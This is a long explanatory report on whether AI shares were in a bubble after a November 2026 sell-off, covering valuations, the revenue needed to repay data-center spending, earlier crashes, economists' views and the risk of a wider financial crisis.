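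Nvidia was worth about $4.4 trillion on November 5. Its data-center business had revenue of $89 billion in the quarter to July. If Nvidia keeps about 55 cents of each dollar, as it has in recent years, that revenue would produce $196 billion of profit a year. Its shares would then have traded at about 22 times current profit, and at a lower multiple of future profit if profit grows. Cisco traded at more than 100 times expected profit in March 2000. Alphabet traded at around 27 times its latest quarterly profit at a yearly rate, excluding investment losses. That ratio hardly changed when its shares fell 12.6% on October 29, because its profit was also 11% lower than analysts had expected.

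### How far to trust the profit forecasts

The build-out raises the profits of the S&P 500 before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. Suppose Nvidia makes a $60 billion profit selling $100 billion of chips to a hyperscaler. Nvidia records the profit at once, while the hyperscaler spreads its cost over five years, at $20 billion a year. Their combined profit is $40 billion higher in the first year, even if the chips earn nothing. If the hyperscaler then stops buying, their combined profit the next year is $20 billion lower than if it had never bought the chips.

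Record profits are partly a result of the spending that worries investors. The net profit margin of S&P 500 companies in the third quarter was the second highest in more than 15 years, according to FactSet. Earnings grew about 29%, down from 33% in the second quarter (Barron's' *Preview* (2026)).

Analysts had raised their forecasts for technology profits by about 17% in the three months to the end of October. MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026) reported that companies were beating estimates by only 2.7%, the narrowest margin in about four years. The average is 7.5%, so the forecasts may no longer leave much room for bad news.

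In 2001, the profits of S&P 500 companies fell by roughly a third. A similar fall would raise November's ratio of 17.7 to about 26, close to the forward ratio of March 2000. But the March 2000 forecasts also proved too high, so shares then were even more expensive relative to the profits companies went on to earn. Technology shares would be as expensive as they were in October 2025 only if the November 2026 forecasts were nearly twice what the companies end up earning.

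Falling prices don't necessarily make shares cheap. By April 10, 2002, the Nasdaq Composite had lost about two thirds of its value, but the forward P/E of the S&P 500 was still at or above 20 (Axios, 2020) because earnings forecasts had fallen along with prices.

### What AI must earn

Another way to test for a bubble is to ask how much revenue would justify the spending. Suppose companies spend $600 billion a year on AI data centers. That is somewhat less than the roughly $730 billion that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest in 2026, because part of their money goes to warehouses and other things. The revenue that one year's purchases must bring in, each year until they wear out, is

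revenue = *C* × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*N*)] ÷ *m*

where *C* is the capex, *r* the return investors require, *N* the life of the equipment in years, and *m* the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. Without the division by *m*, this is the formula for the yearly installment on a loan.

At a 10% return over five years, the installment on $600 billion is $158 billion. CoreWeave keeps 59% of its revenue after running costs, so 60% is a reasonable value for *m*. The purchases must then bring in 158 ÷ 0.60 = $264 billion a year. Other assumptions give these results, in billions of dollars a year:

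| Life of the equipment | 40% left after running costs | 60% left | 80% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 603 | 402 | 302 |
| 5 years | 396 | 264 | 198 |
| 7 years | 308 | 205 | 154 |

The required return affects the answer less. Raising it from 10% to 15% increases the answer from $264 billion to $298 billion. If the return stays at 10% but a quarter of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years, the answer falls to $227 billion.

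These figures cover one year's purchases. Companies that spend the same amount every year soon have several years' worth of equipment in use, and all of it has to pay for itself. With five-year equipment and a 60% margin, the required revenue builds up to $1.3 trillion a year. The equipment's life makes little difference to this total, which is $1.2 trillion with a three-year life and $1.4 trillion with a seven-year life. A shorter life mainly gives companies less time to reach it, three years instead of seven.

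Current AI revenue is hard to measure because the big companies don't report it on a common basis. Nvidia's $89 billion and the $16.4 billion that Dell earned from AI servers in a quarter don't count, because they represent spending on the build-out. Growth in cloud revenue is a better guide. The annualized revenue of Amazon's cloud business grew by about $52 billion over the past year, and that of Google's by $63 billion. Microsoft's Azure probably added about $45 billion, judging by its growth since 2025, when Microsoft last gave its yearly revenue, as more than $75 billion. The three increases total about $160 billion. On the assumptions above, companies needed to bring in $178 billion a year from the $404 billion they spent on technology infrastructure in 2025.

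AI would have nearly paid for the previous year's construction if it had caused all of the growth in cloud revenue. But some of that growth had other causes, and some of the revenue came from AI companies spending their investors' money. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out what AI contributes to Meta's advertising and to other businesses that don't sell computing power.

The revenue needed in future is harder to reach. The three cloud businesses together take in about $450 billion a year from AI and all other services. Their revenue must triple to reach $1.3 trillion, which would take a little over three years at 40% annual growth. If spending rises to $1.2 trillion in 2027, as S&P Global expects, and stays there, the target becomes $2.6 trillion, which would take more than five years to reach at the same growth rate. If cloud customers such as Anthropic spend 70% of their revenue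 on computing, the people and businesses that use AI would have to spend almost $1.9 trillion to support $1.3 trillion of cloud sales.

樊 reports that Morgan Stanley strategists expect data-center capex in 2027 to equal 5% of the combined revenue of S&P 500 companies. By the same formula, keeping up that spending for five years would require AI revenue equal to about 11% of those companies' 2027 revenue. An industry could grow that large, but few have done so in five years. If AI shares are in a bubble, then investors have mostly overestimated how long 40% growth can last, and results up to October 2026 can't show whether they have.

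### Earlier booms and falls

| Episode | Largest loss | Time to regain the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-com crash, 2000–2002 | Nasdaq Composite −78% | 15 years |
| Telecom crash, 2000–2002 | Many network builders went bankrupt | Never, for their shareholders |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia −17% in a day | about 5 months |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Nasdaq Composite −24% from its peak | about 6 months |
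| AI sell-off, up to November 5, 2026 | Nasdaq Composite −11.9% | |

The early path of prices barely helps predict how a fall will end. On April 7, 2000, four weeks after its dot-com peak, the Nasdaq Composite was also down 11.9%, and it lost another 25% the following week.

The health of other shares is also an unreliable guide to the outlook for AI shares. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, points out that the S&P 500 Equal Weight Index, which gives every company the same weight, was still near its record after the sell-off, so the damage was concentrated in AI. But that index rose in 2000 even as the ordinary S&P 500 fell and technology shares collapsed.

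The two falls of 2025 ended quickly for reasons that may not apply in 2026. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had reportedly cost far less to train than its American rivals, and investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. The hyperscalers then raised their spending, which was evidence against that fear. In April, President Trump set off the fall by announcing tariffs and ended it a week later by suspending most of them. The Nasdaq rose 12% on the day of the suspension. No single person can lift the limits on data centers, because they depend on several governors and legislatures and dozens of towns.

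The telecom boom is the closest match to the AI build-out. In the late 1990s, internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but new companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, partly because of a popular claim that traffic doubled every 100 days. Meanwhile, better equipment let each fiber carry far more data. Most of the new fiber sat unused, prices collapsed, and companies such as Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt. Demand had grown very fast, but it still didn't bring in enough revenue to repay the debt.

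Debt is the most important similarity, because a company without debt can wait for demand to catch up. The neoclouds resemble the telecom companies in this respect, while the hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses. The comparison is weakest on unused capacity, since AI chips were fully rented in 2026. A glut could still appear when the equipment planned for 2027 is ready, especially if more efficient models need less computing. It would probably end sooner than the fiber glut, because chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years. It would also leave less for later companies to use, whereas internet companies could use the cheap fiber for decades.

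High profits at suppliers offer limited reassurance because they last only as long as customers can raise money. Most dot-com companies made no profit, but Cisco, which sold networking equipment, was very profitable in 2000 and its shares still fell by more than 80%.

Four earlier cases are too few to give a precise estimate of the chance of a quick recovery. Prices recovered within months in two of them and not in the other two. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 7% to 93%. The uncertainty is even greater because the dot-com and telecom crashes were parts of the same collapse.

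Larger samples have a similar weakness. The brokerage Jefferies found that the S&P 500 has gained an average of 11.9% in the six months after falling more than 4% in a day, according to 樊. Most of those days came in clusters, mainly in 2008 and 2020, so there are far fewer separate episodes than days. Cailianshe's *九年来首次！美股科技股迈入“比大盘便宜”时代* (2026) counts 33 times since 1990 that the index fell for at least four weeks in a row, as it just had. The index was higher three months later about 80% of the time. The exceptions came during the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, when the index kept falling over the following year.

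## What economists and investors said about a bubble

Most people who argued about a bubble after November 5 agreed that AI works and that customers want it. They disagreed about whether the companies building it would earn enough to justify their share prices. Many of the people reporters quoted manage other people's money or earn a living from share trading, so they had a stake in the answer. The academic economists had less at stake and were less certain.

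### Whether investors overreacted

Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives thought investors had panicked. In a November 6 email quoted by Mollman, he compared the sell-off to those of March 2020 and April 2025, which he called "golden buying opportunities". His argument assumes that the Democrats' victory would not end data-center construction and that investors priced shares on Thursday as if it would. The known pauses are indeed too small to explain the fall in chip shares. But Ives made his name by recommending technology shares, so he has a commercial interest in optimism.

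Both of the sell-offs Ives cited as precedents ended with help from the government. In 2020 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero, and in April 2025 President Trump suspended most of his tariffs. The Nasdaq Composite set a new record within three months of each low. In November 2026, however, the Fed was preparing to raise rates. Ives could reply that the threat isn't real, so investors don't need the government's help, and Friday's rebound gave him some support. AMD rose about 11% that day, but it needed to rise 21% to recover Thursday's loss.

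Two weeks later, AI shares had fallen much further. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) quotes a November 20 note in which Ives blamed a "perfect storm" that now included the Fed and Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which Huang reversed the following Monday. Ives still called selling "the wrong move". As a rough check on his advice, closing levels in Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) show that a buyer of the Nasdaq Composite at the close on November 6 had lost 1.8% by November 27, while one who bought at the close on November 20 had gained roughly 6%. That is too short a time to judge either call.

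Rebecca Patterson, an investor and economic researcher, proposed a way to tell panic from a real change of opinion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026), she wrote that forced selling usually lasts for days or weeks. Investors who sell because they expect lower profits have no reason to buy again when it ends. After three weeks the Nasdaq Composite was still 0.8% below its November 5 close, which counts against forced selling as the main cause. The test isn't conclusive, though, because Huang's resignation and other bad news came during those weeks.

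### Whether only the weak companies were in trouble

Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that AI would transform the world but that this didn't make every AI share worth its price. On October 16, Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the hedge fund Solus, had argued more precisely that rising interest rates would cast doubt on the "more speculative tails" of the build-out, and that CoreWeave was the current example (Ma, 2026, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*). He thought good earnings at chip suppliers such as TSMC showed that demand was still strong. If so, the sell-off removes companies that could survive only on cheap loans. Croucher likewise called the sell-off a verdict on how companies finance AI, and hoped it would bring discipline.

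The losses of November 5 don't fit this account well. AMD and Micron are profitable, yet they lost more than CoreWeave. The best reply is that strong companies depend on weak ones. According to Croucher, Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centers. When those customers can't borrow, Nvidia loses sales. But in that case the trouble extends beyond the speculative companies.

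Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., described a gradual loss of faith. "People want a culprit", he said in Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, but he thought expectations had simply been too high. In early October several AI and data-center companies, including the Australian neocloud Firmus Grid, delayed or withdrew share offerings. By his account, investors then moved into AI shares that seemed safer, first chipmakers and later hyperscalers, before selling those too. Hyperscaler shares did hold up longer than those of neoclouds, but chipmaker shares did not, as they started falling right after the October 6 record.

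Berman (2026), in *AI correction not likely over*, argued on November 30 that the correction would probably continue until the neoclouds recovered. A fund that tracks them had lost about half its value in a few months. But if the market was weeding out weak companies, other AI shares could recover even while the neoclouds went bankrupt.

Huang defended CoreWeave on October 15, saying that its "cost of capital is actually decreasing". That day, insurance against a CoreWeave default cost more than twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips.

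### Whether slower construction would last, and whom it would help

Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading, a brokerage that earns commissions whether its clients buy or sell, said on November 5 that the slowdown in data-center construction was the theme "that's going to stick". Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management explained why in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, saying that some data centers already have approval but many still need permits. Opposition to data centers has spread quickly and crosses party lines, which could make it harder for developers to avoid delays by moving to friendlier states.

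O'Rourke and Ives can both be right, because construction can slow for years without ending. The effect on investors depends on how much of that slowdown share prices already reflected. Investors had some warning in August, when Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) quoted the complaint that "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election."

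On November 4, CNBC reported an argument that political resistance could deflate a bubble without bursting it. This argument assumes that companies are building too much and won't stop on their own. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Treasury Partners, later said that slower spending could free up cash at the hyperscalers and "extend the cycle".

The economist Dean Baker, who warned of the US housing bubble years before it burst in 2007, used similar reasoning to explain which companies lost most. In the week of the election, Amazon's shares rose 7.9% while CoreWeave's fell 15.4%. On November 9, Baker argued in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (2026) that voters might have saved hyperscalers such as Amazon from a bad investment, whereas neoclouds such as CoreWeave have no other business to fall back on.

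Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that many people think a large contraction in AI investment could cripple growth even without a crash. One possible reply is that a slowdown over several years gives other industries time to hire the workers and use the electricity that AI no longer needs.

In the week to November 20, Alphabet's shares fell 10.3%, Meta's fell 12.6%, and Microsoft's and Amazon's each fell more than 7%. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) admitted that Alphabet's fall undermined his account of the hyperscalers. He still thought a bubble was deflating, and he welcomed this because he expected a later crash to hurt more people.

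Baker had also proposed watching producer prices for computer products and components, which had been rising at double-digit rates for a year and a half. He considered any slowdown a clear sign of weaker demand. But prices would also rise more slowly if memory makers opened new factories, so the test would need figures on the number of chips sold too.

### Who will earn the profits

AI can be extremely useful and still lose money for the people who paid for it. In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), the Nobel laureate economist Paul Krugman wrote on November 8 that he doubted the companies spending the most could capture enough of the benefits. He argued that if AI was a bubble, its bursting would almost surely cause a recession, but he did not try to settle whether it was one.

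Four days later he discussed the subject with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, who led the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Presidents Biden and Obama respectively. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Furman pointed out that customers can easily switch. Claude can tell a customer who complains about its price how to move to ChatGPT. Google and Facebook had no such problem, because nearly everyone ended up using the same search engine or social network. Furman added that as AI models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes.

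Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the fund manager GMO, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. 金融界's *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (June 2026) summarized an interview in which he said that the big technology companies used to profit from separate monopolies, but that AI had brought them into the same market. He asked whether all the main companies in any market had ever made exceptional profits at once. The closest parallel he could find was the railways, which changed the world but lost money for most of their investors.

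Conger had some evidence of this competition. The price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, has fallen considerably since June. But revenue can rise even when prices fall. If the price halves and usage triples, revenue rises by 50%. The big cloud businesses did grow faster in the third quarter. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's $14 billion public pension fund, thought there was no bubble yet because rents were rising even for old chips. But those rents come from a chip shortage that may not last. O'Brien also said nobody could have much confidence in prices while the timing of AI's benefits was unknowable.

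Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" because planned spending far exceeded any plausible forecast of earnings. According to Ma, the research firm Gartner estimated on October 14 that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing and earn a 12% return. Counting from 2026, that averages $1.7 trillion a year, nearly four times what the three largest cloud businesses take in now.

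Furman's best argument against calling a bubble was that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. Suppose an AI company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and will otherwise be worth $300 billion. Its expected value is

0.05 × $20 trillion + 0.95 × $0.3 trillion = $1.285 trillion

An investor who pays that price will lose 77% of the money in 19 cases out of 20, so a collapse would look exactly like the end of a bubble even though the price was fair. The argument is weak because people can use it to justify almost any price. It also works for only a few companies at a time, because rivals' chances of taking over the same market can't add up to more than 100%.

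Krugman looked for popular enthusiasm and found little. In the late 1990s, bars showed financial news instead of sports, and during the housing boom there were television shows about flipping houses. This time, most of the spending came from large, established companies. That is some evidence against a mania among ordinary Americans, but professionals can get carried away too. In June, fund managers scrambled for shares in SpaceX's offering at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

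In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* columnist James Mackintosh listed how far seven technology companies had fallen from their highs by the end of 2000 and by November 2026. The average fall was 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. All seven survived the dot-com crash, so the list leaves out the worst failures of 2000. Similar losses also don't prove similar causes, and Mackintosh noted that the earlier bust had led to a recession and that there had been none in 2026.

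### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveys global fund managers every month, usually about 200 of them in the week or so before it publishes the results. It released the November survey on November 17, so the managers probably answered after the November 5 sell-off but before the November 20 plunge. Managers answered the October survey before the sell-off and probably before most of the mid-October slide. The December survey wasn't out by December 5. The figures below come from *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) and Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026).

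| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Net share of managers overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| AI bubble is the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event) | 23% | 34% |
| Uncontrolled rise in bond yields is the biggest tail risk | 31–33% | 13% |
| Average share of assets in cash | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| At least one hyperscaler will announce a capex cut within six months | | 52% |
| Companies should increase capital spending | | 16% |
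| Hyperscaler bonds are the likeliest source of a credit crisis | | 38% |
| Expect a recession | | 3% |

A manager is overweight in technology when the fund holds a larger share of it than its benchmark index does. The net figure is the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight. A fall of 25 points, the largest since June 2006, could mean that a quarter of the managers went from overweight to neutral, or that an eighth went from overweight to underweight. Reuters linked the cut to worries that data-center investment would slow after the midterms, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026).

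The 11-point rise in the share of managers naming an AI bubble as their main risk is less striking than it looks, because with about 200 answers a month, chance alone could move the figure by nine points. Managers also had to choose only one risk, so when bond yields fell after the election, many who stopped worrying about yields had to name something else. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) notes that AI also came first in a separate question about what might disrupt markets. Neither question was about whether AI shares were in a bubble. Al Bayan's *أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا منذ 20 عاماً* (2026) reports that 38% of the managers thought companies were overspending on AI.

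The 52% who expected a capex cut weren't necessarily predicting widespread cuts. If five hyperscalers each have an independent 13% chance of cutting, the chance that at least one will is about 50%.

Managers had sold technology shares without leaving the stock market. Their cash holdings fell, and they were looking for opportunities elsewhere, according to *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* (פדובה, 2026). When they predicted the best-performing index of 2027, the Nasdaq still tied for first place with 21% of the answers (Paperjam's *IA*). Bank of America's strategists concluded that the euphoria was over but that investors weren't yet frightened enough for shares to be a bargain. In the past, the best time to buy technology shares was when managers were underweight.

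These survey answers help in judging how much managers could still sell, but they are a poor guide to whether prices are too high. In November 2025, 45% of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, compared with 34% in November 2026. Yet the Nasdaq Composite rose by more than 20% between the November 2025 survey and its record on October 6, 2026.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

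Ma lists many earlier alarms, including Nvidia's rise past each new trillion dollars of market value, the release of DeepSeek's model and the Iran war. Shares went on to new records after all of them. In October, Greenhaus asked "how many canaries have we killed in the coal mine" and saw no reason to take CoreWeave's troubles more seriously. That is a fair criticism of people who treat every setback as the end, but someone who dismisses every alarm is right only until a crash comes. Six weeks after Greenhaus spoke, the indexes were well below their records.

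In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated warnings he has been giving since August 2023. The table shows how the Nasdaq Composite moved after his first warning and after three from 2025.

| Who | When | Warning | Change to the October 6, 2026 record | Change to November 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | August 2023 | Generative AI might be a financial dud | +102% | +78% |
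| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | August 2025 | AI is in a bubble | +28% | +12% |
| Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings | October 2025 | AI spending looks like a bubble | +23% | +8% |
| Michael Burry | November 2025 | Bets against AI shares | +16% | +2% |

How good Bernstein and Cummings's warning looks depends a lot on the date used to judge it. By November 20, the Nasdaq Composite was roughly back where it had been when they published it, and an investor who had sold at publication and bought Treasury bills would have been slightly ahead. A week later, the index was about 7% above that level. Bernstein had meanwhile grown more worried, because companies that used to pay for AI out of their earnings were now borrowing for it.

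Burry did better on Nvidia than the table suggests. Its shares were about 12% lower on November 5, 2026 than when his bets became public. But he had used options, which would be worthless if they expired before the price fell. *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reports that on November 12 Burry was still worried about how Nvidia's customers account for the cost of their chips, which he had also complained about a year earlier.

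Marcus's predictions that OpenAI would lose its lead and that companies with similar models would fight price wars both held up well. His broader suggestion of a financial dud did not, at least for suppliers. Nvidia was worth about $1 trillion when he made that suggestion and about $4.4 trillion after the sell-off. Marcus could answer that he was writing about the companies that make the models, and that they still struggle to make a profit.

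Grantham correctly identified bubbles in Japan in 1989, in internet shares in 2000 and in housing before 2008, but he was early each time. GMO's assets shrank from $30 billion to $20 billion during the dot-com boom as clients left, then grew to $165 billion in the four years after the crash. GMO can therefore gain a great deal from a crash it predicted. Grantham admits the current boom has surprised him. He thinks a bubble was starting to deflate in 2022 until the release of ChatGPT interrupted it.

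Two of his colleagues at GMO, Inker and Pease (2026), came closer on the cause. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, they suggested before the sell-off that the trigger might be a flood of new shares, not weaker demand for AI. Investors often have to sell other holdings to buy into a huge offering. The failed offerings of early October suggest that buyers were already short of money or less willing to buy, and AI shares plunged the day after Anthropic's record offering on November 19. Other bad news arrived at about the same time, so the timing only weakly supports their explanation.

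Furman made a bad forecast of his own in April 2017, when he called Tesla a bubble because it was worth more than Ford or General Motors while making fewer than 100,000 cars. Its shares have since risen about 2,000% and would have to fall 95% to return to their price at the time. He now keeps his savings in a global stock fund, which he says amounts to betting against a bubble. Bernstein has sold less than his diagnosis might suggest. The only change he mentioned was that he no longer owns any SpaceX shares.

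## Market concentration and the risk of a wider financial crisis

Anyone whose retirement savings tracked the S&P 500 was heavily exposed to AI in November 2026. At the end of 2025, seven companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up about 35% of the index. Their weight may have been a little lower by the time of the sell-off, since Nvidia had fallen slightly over the year while the index had risen.

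The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a company's weight grows when its shares rise faster than the rest. Nvidia's value more than quadrupled between August 2023 and the sell-off, while the index rose by roughly two thirds. Nvidia's weight therefore grew from a little under 3% to about 7%, which didn't require index funds to buy more of its shares.

If a group that makes up 35% of the index falls 8%, it takes off

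0.35 × 8% = 2.8 points

and the other 65% would have to rise 4.3% to make up for it.

The weight of the "Magnificent Seven" in the S&P 500 is a poor measure of how much of the market depended on AI. The seven lost about $1 trillion on November 5, according to Mollman. Nvidia alone lost around $450 billion. The companies in the index had been worth roughly $65 trillion the evening before, so the seven took about 1.5 points off the index, a third of its 4.4% fall. If they still made up 35% of the index, they fell about 4.4% as a group, no more than the market did. The other two thirds of the fall came from the rest of the index, which includes AMD, Micron and many other companies that depend on the AI build-out.

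### When a fall in shares becomes a financial crisis

A stock sell-off can become a financial crisis only if the losses reach institutions that have borrowed money and must sell when prices fall. A shareholder without debts can lose half the value of a portfolio and wait rather than sell.

Suppose a fund owns $100 of assets, $80 of it bought with borrowed money, and its lenders won't let it owe more than four times its own money. If the assets fall 5%, the fund has $95 of assets and only $15 of its own money. It can now owe no more than $60, so it must sell $20 of assets, about a fifth of what it owns, to repay its lenders. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again and other funds have to sell.

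The size of a loss is a poor guide to the economic damage it causes. Owners of Nasdaq shares lost about $5 trillion between 2000 and 2002, but the United States had only a mild recession. Losses on risky American mortgages in 2007 and 2008 were much smaller, but they did more damage because banks and funds had financed the mortgages with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew.

Hedge funds are the investors most like the fund in the example. According to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, their borrowing was at its highest since records began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for much of it. Hedge funds use the money to trade government bonds and interest-rate contracts as well as shares, so a loss on AI shares could force them to sell bonds unrelated to AI.

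### Households, pension funds and index funds

Economists usually estimate that households cut yearly spending by two to five cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. US shares lost roughly $3 trillion on November 5. If Americans own four fifths of them and cut spending by three cents per dollar lost, they would spend $72 billion less over a year, or about 0.2% of GDP. That is too little to cause a recession, and the rebound after November 5 made it smaller.

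US shares were worth about $75 trillion. By the same calculation, a 40% fall would reduce spending by $720 billion, more than 2% of GDP, before counting any cut in data-center construction. That could cause a recession even if every bank stayed healthy.

A fall in share prices would force few households to sell their homes or default. According to 樊's summary, household debt has been falling relative to GDP and is below its historical median, and most homeowners have substantial equity in their homes. Late payments on car loans are well above their median, but people who struggle with car loans seldom own many shares.

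Index funds spread losses to millions of savers, but they rarely make a crisis worse by themselves, because most don't borrow. They sell only when their investors withdraw money. Since they sell each stock in proportion to its weight, an S&P 500 fund that faces $100 of withdrawals sells about $35 of the seven biggest technology companies and $65 of everything else. Heavy withdrawals would therefore hurt companies that have no connection to AI.

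Many pension funds do the opposite and buy after a fall. A fund that aims to hold 60% shares and 40% bonds has too few shares after a 4.4% drop, so it sells about $1 of bonds for every $100 it manages and buys shares with the money. But some pension funds have taken on risks that could make them sell shares instead. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), which summarizes the latest financial stability report from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns that pension funds and insurers hold more derivatives and more hard-to-sell assets. When a derivative's price moves the wrong way, its owner may have to hand over cash the same day. An owner who can't sell a private loan that quickly will sell shares or government bonds instead. These institutions also rely increasingly on the same asset managers, so they may all try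 to sell at once.

### Banks, private credit and insurers

The largest US banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to companies involved in the AI build-out, according to the Fed report. These include big technology companies, data-center developers, the separate legal entities that own AI projects, private credit funds and electric utilities (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

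Exposure is the amount a bank has at stake, not what it expects to lose, and a loan to Microsoft or a utility is fairly safe. If borrowers defaulted on a quarter of the $1 trillion and the banks recovered 60% of that money, the banks would lose $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital after hypothetical losses of about $550 billion. American banks could therefore probably survive an AI bust, unless it came with a deep recession that also caused losses on other loans.

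Banks have passed some of the risk to others. Private credit funds lend investors' money to companies, and banks lend to the funds. If a fund has borrowed $40 of every $100 it lends, its investors lose their $60 before the bank loses anything. This protects banks but makes it hard to see who will bear a loss. The riskier debt that finances data centers belongs to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses and often trade on the stock exchange) and other private lenders. The Fed and IMF figures in these accounts don't show how much each group holds.

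Private credit was under some strain before the sell-off. Share prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Such limits save a fund from selling its loans cheaply, but they also give investors a reason to ask for their money early. Many direct-lending funds have also promised to lend more whenever their borrowers ask. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that in a crisis the borrowers might all ask while the funds' investors are trying to withdraw their money.

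The biggest technology companies back much of this lending. Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet. They also have more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Data-center developers, like neoclouds, borrow against such commitments. The seven companies' ordinary debt is around $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by mid-year, while Fed governor Michael Barr expected it to reach that level by year-end.

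These lease commitments shift risk from the developers' lenders to the big companies. If demand for AI disappoints, Microsoft still owes the rent, so its shareholders lose money while the lender gets paid. That would help prevent a crisis, because shareholders can't demand their money back. The lenders are protected only while the leases last and the big companies can pay.

### How circular financing works

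Some of the money that AI companies spend on chips comes from the chipmakers. Suppose Nvidia pays $2 billion for a stake in a neocloud. Lenders add $8 billion, partly because Nvidia guarantees that the chips will still be worth at least $3 billion in three years. The neocloud then spends it all on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records $10 billion in sales, $2 billion of which came from its own investment.

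If AI companies rent the chips at good prices, the neocloud repays its lenders and Nvidia's stake gains value. If rents collapse and the neocloud fails, Nvidia loses its $2 billion stake. If the chips are worth only $1 billion when the guarantee falls due, Nvidia must also pay the lenders $2 billion. Nvidia also loses a customer at a time when other neoclouds are probably cutting their orders.

The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which customers received about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt financing in exchange for committing to $1.4 trillion of future purchases. Even if the customers spend all $950 billion on those purchases, they will have to find the other $450 billion from their own customers or from new investors.

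If one of the funded companies runs into trouble, Vamvakidis and Wu expect its suppliers' revenue forecasts to fall, along with the value of the suppliers' investments in it, which would then weaken the debt in these deals. Three weeks before the sell-off, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reported Wu's warning of a "triple whammy".

Sellers have long financed their buyers. Carmakers lend to people who buy cars, and this causes little trouble because most drivers can repay the loan from their wages. During the telecom boom, the equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to young network companies and lost billions after they failed. The AI deals are safe if the people and businesses that use AI eventually pay for the chips. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes this underlying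 demand hard to gauge.

Share prices after Jensen Huang's resignation are some evidence that investors see the neoclouds as dependent on Nvidia. Before the market opened on November 12, Nvidia was down 10.3% and CoreWeave 13.6%, while AMD and Broadcom, which make competing chips, were up, according to *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Huang's personal conduct did not affect CoreWeave's customers or buildings, so its investors were probably worried about losing Nvidia's support. But CoreWeave had risen more than 27% the day before, and some investors may just have been taking profits.

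### The official assessments

In November, two of the four latest official assessments were out of date on the sell-off. The Fed's is the easiest to misread because it came out eight days after the sell-off but generally used information from before October 29.

| Institution | Published | Written before or after November 5 | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | October 13 | Before | An AI-driven market correction is one of three growing risks, with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks |
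| Federal Reserve | November 13 | Before | Banks are "sound and resilient", but AI debt and complex financing are growing fast |
| ECB | November 18 | After, with some data up to November 10 | Banks have little direct exposure to AI but close links to other lenders that may have more |
| Bank of England | November 26 | After | Spillovers between markets have been limited, but AI financing makes them more likely in future |

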